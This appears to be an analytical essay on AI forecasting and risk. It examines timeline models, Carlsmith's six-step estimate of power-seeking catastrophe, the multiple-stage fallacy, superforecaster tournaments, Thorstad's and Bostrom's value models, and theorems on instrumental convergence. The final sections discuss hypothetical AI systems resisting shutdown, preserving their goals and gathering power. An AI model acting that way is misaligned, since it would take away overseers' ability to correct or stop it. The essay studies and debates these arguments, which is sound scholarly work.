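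If we use Anthropic's 26% for August in the rough calculation anyway, the date moves from September 2031 to late 2032. The speed of the change matters far more. The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in six months, about eight times as fast as the middle of Kwa's ranges implies. At that pace, Claude would lead 99% of the work by mid-2027. Six months of ratings are weak evidence for that forecast, especially since a model may start to lead many kinds of work at once when it becomes reliable enough. But they are relevant to the speed of automation, one of the two inputs that move Kwa's date most.

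### Would any reasonable model say before 2036?

Kwa also thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or people deliberately slow it down. Kwa uses "wall" to mean something like growth in computing and labour slowing around 2030, with no breakthroughs in AI design and no useful new ways for companies to spend money.

This exception covers many of the reasons someone might expect a later date. The claim still has some content, because even without a wall, automation could be slow and software could quickly get harder to improve. Kwa found that both effects would have to be strong to push the date past 2036. But the claim comes from trying variations of the AI Futures Model, and Kwa couldn't usefully test the small model on earlier years because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

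The AI Futures Project reports that other models also give early dates. Epoch AI's GATE gives 2034 for human-level AI at its median settings, and Davidson's takeoff model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated data. Like Kwa's model, both measure progress in effective compute, so they share much of its structure.

A more independent check uses AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. This calculation uses neither effective compute nor time horizons, so its agreement with Kwa's date is stronger evidence than GATE's. But it assumes that revenue can keep growing at the same rate until it is 5,000 times as large, so the agreement gives us no reason to think a wall is unlikely. To show that, forecasters would need evidence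 about chip production, investment and the returns to new research.

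## Do estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe respond to the numbers that go into them?

Timeline models start from things people can measure, such as companies' revenue or the length of tasks that AI can do. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rely much more on judgement, because no such catastrophe has happened. Forecasters often break the catastrophe into steps, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

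### Six steps to 5%

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known estimate of this kind. It estimates the risk that, by 2070, humanity will permanently lose control to AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Carlsmith counts such a loss of control as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

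The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to estimate the probabilities of the same steps. The table compares Carlsmith's numbers with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023, reported in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
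|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5% |
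| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for every step, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Modest changes to the inputs are enough to produce an estimate that high. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five steps and raising the last to 100% gives 13%.

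Open Philanthropy also published twelve reviews of the report. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Seven of the twelve were below 5%. Small disagreements about individual steps compound quickly when the probabilities are multiplied. Leopold Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith on three of the six steps, but put the first at 25%, the loss of power at 20% and the last at 50%. His overall estimate was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's.

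So the formula does respond to its inputs, since halving any one of them halves the answer. But most people prefer not to give extreme probabilities, and moderate ones lead to predictable answers.

### What the form does to moderate numbers

Suppose a reader is unsure about all six steps and gives each a chance between 30% and 70%. Whatever numbers the reader picks in that range, the estimated chance of catastrophe is below 12%. Suppose the reader instead thinks of six safeguards that must all hold to prevent a catastrophe, and gives each the same 30% to 70% chance of holding. The estimated chance of catastrophe is then at least 88%.

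| Chance given to each item | Catastrophe if it needs all six steps | Catastrophe if survival needs all six safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 98% |
| 70% | 12% | 88% |
| 80% | 26% | 74% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 95% | 74% | 26% |

The structure of an estimate assumes either that catastrophe requires a long chain of conditions or that survival does. For anyone who avoids extreme probabilities, that assumption nearly determines the conclusion before they choose any numbers.

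The estimate also depends on how many probabilities are multiplied together. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful, people ban the research, AI's goals turn out to be safe, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of catastrophe is 6.25%.

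Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, adds a fifth item for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Giving this item a probability of 50% halves the risk to 3.1%. If it turns out to contain four separate stories, each given 50%, the risk falls to 0.39%. The estimate falls because there are more stories to list, although the reader has learned nothing about how dangerous AI is. Keeping the whole category at 50% would avoid the second drop, but someone who is completely ignorant has no reason to prefer 50% for the category over 50% for each story.

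Grossi also makes a better-justified adjustment. If half of the ways to oversee AI rely on safe AI, they won't help once the attempt to make AI safe has failed. Oversight then has a 25% chance of working instead of 50%, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave him about a 50% chance of passing each one, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave about 75%.

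Yudkowsky used this example to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, multiplies their probabilities and gets an answer that is too low. People may overlook other routes to the outcome, and they tend to choose middling probabilities. They also find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened.

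For example, suppose the world is equally likely to be careless about AI, in which case each of six steps has an 80% chance, or careful, in which case each has a 20% chance. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 68%. If the first five happen, the chance of the sixth is almost 80%. Multiplying these conditional chances gives 13%, about eight times as much.

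Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that Silver's 2% estimate might have been reasonable in August 2015, when Trump's success surprised many people. The clearer mistake was to give each of the last two stages a 50% chance, even assuming Trump had already passed the first four. One surprising nomination is also too little evidence to estimate how often this method fails.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities had been conditional all along and that he knew of only one likely route to success. He agreed that it is hard to imagine earlier steps succeeding. His first version had also included so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later corrected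 this.

Kaufman still thought breaking a forecast into steps was usually a good idea. Businesses do it to predict how many potential customers will buy something, and he said it worked much better than guessing the total. This example applies less well to AI risk, because a business can count how many customers complete each step.

Yudkowsky recommended never reasoning this way, which seems too strong, because the steps show where people disagree. The superforecasters thought Carlsmith's first three steps were more likely than he did and the last three much less likely, which a single overall probability would not have shown.

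*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which listing many alternative routes to an event can make it look too likely. With ten independent routes to disaster, raising the chance of each from 5% to 10% raises the overall chance of disaster from 40% to 65%.

### Soares and Carlsmith on the number of steps

Soares worried in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's 5% estimate came mostly from the method. Reasonable uncertainty about each step pulls the answer towards 1 in 64 (1.6%) with six steps and 1 in 8 (12.5%) with three. Carlsmith had tried both versions, and 5% lies between the two figures. Soares's quick guesses gave 69% with six steps and 77% with three, and he suspected that even 77% was too low.

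Carlsmith got about 5% both ways, but this is a weak check, since he was used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his numbers consistent. The superforecasters' answers are more informative, because they put the overall risk at 1%, five times what their medians for the six steps imply. Some of that difference may come from multiplying medians taken from different people. That can't explain the gap for Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, whose six numbers multiply to 44% but whose overall estimate was 65%. His overall estimate may, however, include catastrophes that skip one of the steps.

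Soares also pointed out that survival could be the outcome that needs several things to go right. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone might give these chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves only a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares offered these numbers as an illustration, not as his own view.)

Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if at least one of the three were missing. This possibility changes the estimate a lot. If humanity survived in half of those cases, its overall chance of survival would be 61%.

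He also argued that some events do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, we should multiply the probabilities. His own steps seem closer to necessary than the three conditions for survival, because people can't lose power to advanced AI that nobody has built. He doubted that catastrophes that skip a step make up anything close to half of the total risk.

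But he was considering a higher number for his fifth step. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be capable of taking over completely. Yudkowsky thought people underestimate this kind of link between steps, and writing "given the earlier steps" beside each number doesn't guarantee that the forecaster has allowed for it.

### Replacing single numbers with ranges

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates, posting as Froolow, tried to deal with uncertainty about the steps by giving each one a distribution of possible values. Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3%.

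The careless and careful worlds help to show what changes when an estimate uses ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose now that each of the six steps is independently assigned a probability of 20% or 80%, with equal odds, so there are 64 equally likely combinations. The average risk is still 1.6%, because the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages. But the median is only 0.4%, and the seven most dangerous combinations account for about two thirds of the average. So most worlds can be fairly safe even though the average risk hasn't fallen. Bates therefore wanted funders to put more effort into finding out whether our world is one of the dangerous ones.

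The headline figure also depends on how we average. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low risks much more influence than an ordinary average. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 50% risk and the other with a 0.1% risk. The ordinary average is 25%. The odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 999, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 32, or a risk of 3%.

Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* questioned this choice. One asked what could justify averaging across possible worlds this way. Another thought the method was a good default, with several exceptions, for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord had argued against it. The ordinary average seems right for possible worlds. If we are equally likely to be in either of the two worlds above, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, and treating it as 3% would lead us to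 accept very bad bets.

Bates had also kept the structure of the argument fixed, and acknowledged this. One critic expected uncertainty about the structure to raise the estimate considerably, but it could also lower the estimate. In a later analysis, the estimated risk fell by about a third when the alignment problem could be solved either before or after dangerous AI arrived.

Links between the steps matter at least as much. If it is equally likely that all six steps have an 80% chance or that all six have a 20% chance, the average risk is 13%. If each step varies independently over the same range, the average is 1.6%. Carlsmith had also sampled from ranges, and warned that this missed some of the links.

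### Twenty-two people and eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied whether people change their estimates when they hear the other side's arguments. From June to October 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster.

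A catastrophe here meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one was 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters. Large differences remained after months of debate. Some of the disagreement may reflect who took part, since 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

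In April and May 2023 the Institute ran a smaller project, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and all the worried participants were experts. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing.

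| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

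These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because an existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and humanity could lose power to AI without either happening.

The participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

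### Fixed worldviews or uninformative questions?

The changes may be so small because the two groups see the world differently in ways that no forecast about AI will settle. The sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

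The other explanation is that events before 2030 don't reveal much about 2100. If the sceptics expect AI to overtake humanity in 2450, an uneventful 2030 fits both their view and that of someone who expects it in 2045. This is an identification problem, so even perfectly open-minded people would keep disagreeing.

An example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows how little an open-minded person might expect their estimate to change. Someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks a question has a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates must average 25%, since anyone who expected to become less worried overall should already be less worried. The question is fairly informative by the study's measure, but there is an 80% chance that the answer would move the estimate by less than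 five percentage points.

Some participants also responded to events. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. That could reflect group loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take their peers' change of mind as a sign of surprising new information.

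The study can't show how much each explanation contributes, since both predict small changes. But participants also said in advance how they would respond to particular results, so researchers will be able to check. In another of the study's examples, a sceptic at 1% would move to 3.4% after one answer and to 0.4% after the other. If sceptics like this see the first answer and move to about 3.4%, the questions were probably weak evidence. If they stay at 1% and can't point to anything else they have learned since 2023, their worldview is probably keeping their estimate fixed, and they may be relying on an argument that no evidence could change.

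## Can the case for reducing a risk be independent of how large the risk is?

In a simple model that the philosopher Toby Ord discussed in *The Precipice* (2020), cutting a risk by a tenth has the same value whether the risk is large or small. By the end of the 2023 study, the worried participants put the risk of an AI catastrophe more than 150 times as high as the sceptics did, but in this model that difference would not change the value of cutting the risk by a tenth.

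### Why the risk cancels

Suppose each century of human history is worth v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r, forever. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the first is worth v × (1 − r) on average, the second v × (1 − r)², and so on. The whole future is then worth

v × (1 − r)/r

Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f) × r, without changing the risk in later centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, proves that the reduction is worth f × v, whatever r is. The table shows the result when f is 10%.

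| Risk per century | Value of the future, in centuries | Value after the cut | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99.1 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Like mass in the pendulum equation, r appears twice and cancels out. The cut saves humanity from extinction this century with probability f × r, which increases with the risk. If humanity is saved, it can expect v/r of value, which is lower at higher risk because the future is likely to be shorter. The expected value of the cut is the product of the two, f × v, which doesn't depend on r. For example, a 10% cut has a 5% chance of saving an expected two centuries when the risk is 50%, and a 0.1% chance of saving an expected 100 centuries when the risk is 1%, so the expected gain is a tenth of a century in both cases.

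The result also limits how much reducing the risk can be worth. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only one century. Thorstad uses this to argue against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. If an action lowers this century's risk by a trillionth, it is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

### Changing one assumption at a time

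The size of the risk cancels out only when an action cuts the risk by a given proportion. An action that instead removes a fixed amount f is worth f × v/r. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.1 centuries when the risk is 1%, but only 0.002 centuries when it is 50%. Better screening that would stop a tenth of all engineered pandemics makes a proportional cut, while closing one dangerous laboratory removes a fixed amount.

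This independence also requires every century to be worth the same. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much and so on, a proportional cut is worth f × v/r. A 10% cut then gains half a century at a risk of 20% and 50 centuries at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut gains 4.5 centuries at 20% and nearly 50,000 at 0.2%.

With either change, the action's value depends on r again, but it falls as r rises. The same is true if the action lowers the risk in every century. Permanently cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, gains only five ninths of a century. Thorstad concludes that people who think existential risk is high have less reason to think that reducing it has astronomical value.

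The most important assumption is that the risk never falls. Suppose it stays at r for some number of centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century. Thorstad's formula gives these values for a 10% cut in this century's risk, in centuries:

| Risk during the dangerous period | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
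| 20% | 20 | 8.3 | 0.39 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 50 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts one century, the value is proportional to r, as most people would expect. If it lasts five, the value rises until r is about 20% and then falls, because at higher risks humanity would probably die out in one of the other four centuries anyway. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second would do better to enjoy the time left.

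### Will the danger pass?

Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and he doesn't expect it to stay that high. According to Thorstad, Ord sees humanity as an immature agent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, and then act to reduce the risk. Thorstad replies that this lacks detail and that the gains look too small. China and India each have more than 15% of the world's population, so the government of a united world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country's government has now.

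Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the economic case for a falling risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. A commenter on an earlier forum post by Thorstad argues similarly. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a falling risk, but objects that in Aschenbrenner's model danger comes from consumption, whereas the largest risks are supposed to come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, and people who worry about existential risk usually complain that societies don't. Settling other planets would also reduce risk by protecting people from asteroids, but it probably wouldn't protect them from a hostile superintelligence.

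Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This is a large omission for AI risk, because many people who expect a dangerous transition to advanced AI also expect stability afterward.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance that humanity ever brings the risk close to zero. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 1% chance that it drops to 0.01% after this century. The 10% cut is then worth 2.1 centuries instead of 0.1. If the risk starts at 1% instead of 20%, the cut is worth only 0.2 centuries. So even a small doubt that the risk is constant makes the value of the cut depend on the size of the risk again.

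This objection seems to me too strong to ignore, but it makes nearly all the value depend on a possibility we consider 99% likely to be false.

### When the future outweighs the probability

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) relies on such large stakes throughout. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. An action that lowers the chance of losing them by 0.000001 percentage points, or 10⁻⁸, saves 100 million lives on average, and one a thousand times less effective still saves 100,000. Whether the risk is 1% or 50% then hardly affects the decision to work on reducing it.

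The conclusion is still very sensitive to later risks. In Bostrom's example, a century contains a billion lives. If every later century carries a 1% risk, humanity can expect to last about 100 centuries, and reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves an expected 1,000 lives. For the same reduction to save 100 million, the later risk has to be about one in ten million per century.

Other critics object to letting enormous stakes make up for tiny probabilities, which philosophers call fanaticism. Bostrom himself described the problem in 2009, in a story about an unarmed mugger who persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a vast reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks it is that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make up for it.

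The mathematician Olle Häggström gave a political example in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. A US president learns that someone in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of completing a weapon that would kill everyone. By Bostrom's arithmetic, destroying Germany would kill about 80 million people but save ten billion lives on average. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström repeats his worry that politicians might take Bostrom's claim literally.

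Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level, but this also has strange results. If a safety measure lowers the risk of death by one in 100 million for each of 300 million people, it saves three lives on average, even though each person could dismiss their own benefit as negligible. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a different reply, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If he is right, the argument doesn't depend on a tiny probability of a long future. But a single donor's chance of affecting that future could still be tiny.

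### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different conclusion by leaving future generations out. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or let them live for another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy when

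(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. That limit depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting could make the launch safer, but people would die in the meantime. Bostrom therefore calculates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. The last two columns below discount future years of life by 3% a year.

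| Yearly fall in the risk | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 95% risk now | 50%, discounted | 95%, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years | 29 years | 93 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |

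(Bostrom's paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31, but that doesn't match its own formula.)

Without discounting, the starting risk has a limited effect for a reason that we can find in the formula. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and s the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If waiting is worthwhile at all, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

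(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the model recommends launching once it reaches 19%, whether it began at 20%, 50% or 95%. At that point, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but people would have about a 2% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. A higher starting risk only lengthens the wait to reach 19%, which grows logarithmically with the starting risk.

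Discounting makes the starting risk matter much more when safety progress is slow. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years are worth about 18, so the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom also considers a better quality of life after the launch, changing rates of safety progress, and safety tests that inform the decision. He finds that long delays are usually best only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is fairly slow. He summarizes his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards advanced AI and then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it, when safety researchers can study the real system.

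All these versions assume that only people now alive count. Suppose we also count 10,000 years of future people's lives for each person alive today, and that these future people would exist with or without superintelligence unless it killed everyone. The limit for launching now falls from 97% to 12%, and with a million years per person it falls to 0.14%. A defender could reply that superintelligence might protect future generations from other dangers or allow many more of them to exist, but then the case for launching would depend on those benefits rather than on the lives of people today.

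### What the critics answered

Häggström objects that Bostrom counts years of well-being and largely ignores what people want, including what they want for future generations. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before risking everyone's lives, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter thought the paper's choice of ethical framework determined its answer in advance. The same framework would imply that earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on very small chances of immortality.

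Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this framework as the whole of ethics, but considers it worth studying as one part of a more complex view. He said the paper's title makes the restriction clear. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. In the paper, he wrote that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A commenter who defended him cited a survey in which people, when asked directly, didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad.

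Bostrom's defence works for a conditional claim about what would be best for people alive today. But the paper also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, in a sentence that doesn't repeat the condition. A reader who gives even modest weight to future generations has no reason to accept the analogy.

DaystarEld raises a problem that remains even if only living people count. Medicine might extend their lives considerably without superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that this could justify a much longer delay, but he never estimates how likely such medicine is. If people had 200 years left instead of 40, and the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait under the undiscounted model would be 24 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 4% instead of 19%.

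### How much growth is worth a risk of extinction?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a related question about money in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the simpler of the paper's two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can switch AI off at any time and keep the gains.

Jones assumes that a year of life is currently worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and another year of life matters more. How soon it reaches 10 depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.

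| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Best time to run AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 years | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| An eighth as much | 2.4 years | 1.3-fold | 2% |

In the second row, even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is today, so no amount of growth could justify more than a 14% chance of extinction. The first row has no such limit.

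The answer also depends heavily on the risk itself. If the value of an extra dollar halves when consumption doubles, society should run AI for 140 years at a yearly risk of 0.5%, for 40 years at 1% and not at all at 2%.

Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing AI to make it safer. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had searched only for the best choice near its starting point, and that the corrected version recommended pausing in some cases. An error like this can make a model's answer look more stable than it is.

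According to Bostrom, Jones also found that society should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates. This helps explain why he and Jones reach such different results. Growth makes each year of life richer, but the benefits diminish quickly, while Bostrom's superintelligence adds years. Bostrom also tested a case where extra years become less valuable, but in his main test, doubling the length of a life reduces the value of another year by only about 16%. Without discounting, that lowers the highest acceptable risk for launching now from 97% to 93%.

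## Can an argument about AI hold for almost any goal and survive any evidence?

Bostrom is better known for an older argument, whose conclusion is the same for almost any goal an AI might have. An AI that calculates digits of pi and an AI that looks for a cure for cancer both need computers and electricity, and neither can continue if someone switches it off. If this is true of almost every goal, we can predict, without knowing a very capable AI's goal, that it will gather resources and resist shutdown.

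The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in 2008, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom listed survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources among the things that would help with most goals. He also defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If so, intelligence alone would not give an AI kind goals, and an AI with other goals might compete with people for resources.

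### Three outcomes against one

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. (This is Alexander Turner, not the Turner who compared World3 with data.)

Suppose an AI can either let people shut it down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We give the four outcomes rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the AI always chooses the outcome with the highest reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so the AI stays on in the other 18, or 75%.

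We can see why without listing all 24 orders. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's makes the AI stay on to reach A. Swapping with B or C does the same, so every order that favours shutdown has three partners that favour staying on. The size of the rewards makes no difference, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 1,000 would also give 75%. Turner and colleagues proved a more general version. Under certain conditions, if the outcomes open to one choice include a copy of those open to another, at least as many orders favour the first choice as the second, whatever rewards we start with.

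So the rewards cancel for a known reason, much as mass does in the pendulum equation. But the result depends on how the AI chooses. If staying on first takes the AI to a corridor with doors to A, B and C, an AI that cares only about its next step compares shutdown with the corridor alone. Each then has the higher reward half the time.

The AI doesn't have to choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many decision-makers whose choices change when their target changes. For example, an AI that picks each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward would stay on at least 60% of the time under each of the 24 orders. An AI that obeyed every shutdown command regardless of its rewards would be an exception.

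The word "most" also depends on counting every order equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random. Suppose they make shutdown the best outcome 90% of the time, and all 24 orders are equally likely in the remaining cases. Then the AI stays on in 7.5% of cases instead of 75%. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

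Turner later became much more critical of this work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the theorem, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In the theorem, the AI tries to get as much reward as possible. In practice, developers use rewards to adjust a neural network during training, and the finished network may aim at something else or at nothing in particular.

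### Wanting money without robbing a bank

Even if power would help an AI with almost any goal, the AI may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to build up resources would delay the milk.

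An argument for catastrophe also has to show that the AI would seek enough power to push humanity aside. Most people want some money, but very few try to rule the world. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about countries, which may seek power but still care a little about people elsewhere.

A defender of Bostrom could answer that people hold back because of values that an AI with a randomly chosen goal would lack. Thorstad replies that training doesn't choose goals at random. Gallow instead assumes, for the sake of argument, that goals are random and asks what a perfectly rational AI would then do.

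The answer is less dramatic than Bostrom's list. In a single choice between two acts, random desires favour each act half the time. Gallow does find three biases. The AI tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance and acts that give it more choices later, which is why it stays on in the example above. It also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. That makes three possible results. If each is equally likely to be the one it likes best, it keeps its desires two thirds of the time. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a more recent paper, denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.)

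An AI that prefers to have more choices may still risk its own survival. In one example, an AI can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again, for up to ten rounds. It has 11 possible plans, and only one begins with the safe option. If it is equally likely to follow any of them, it will probably start by playing Russian roulette. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

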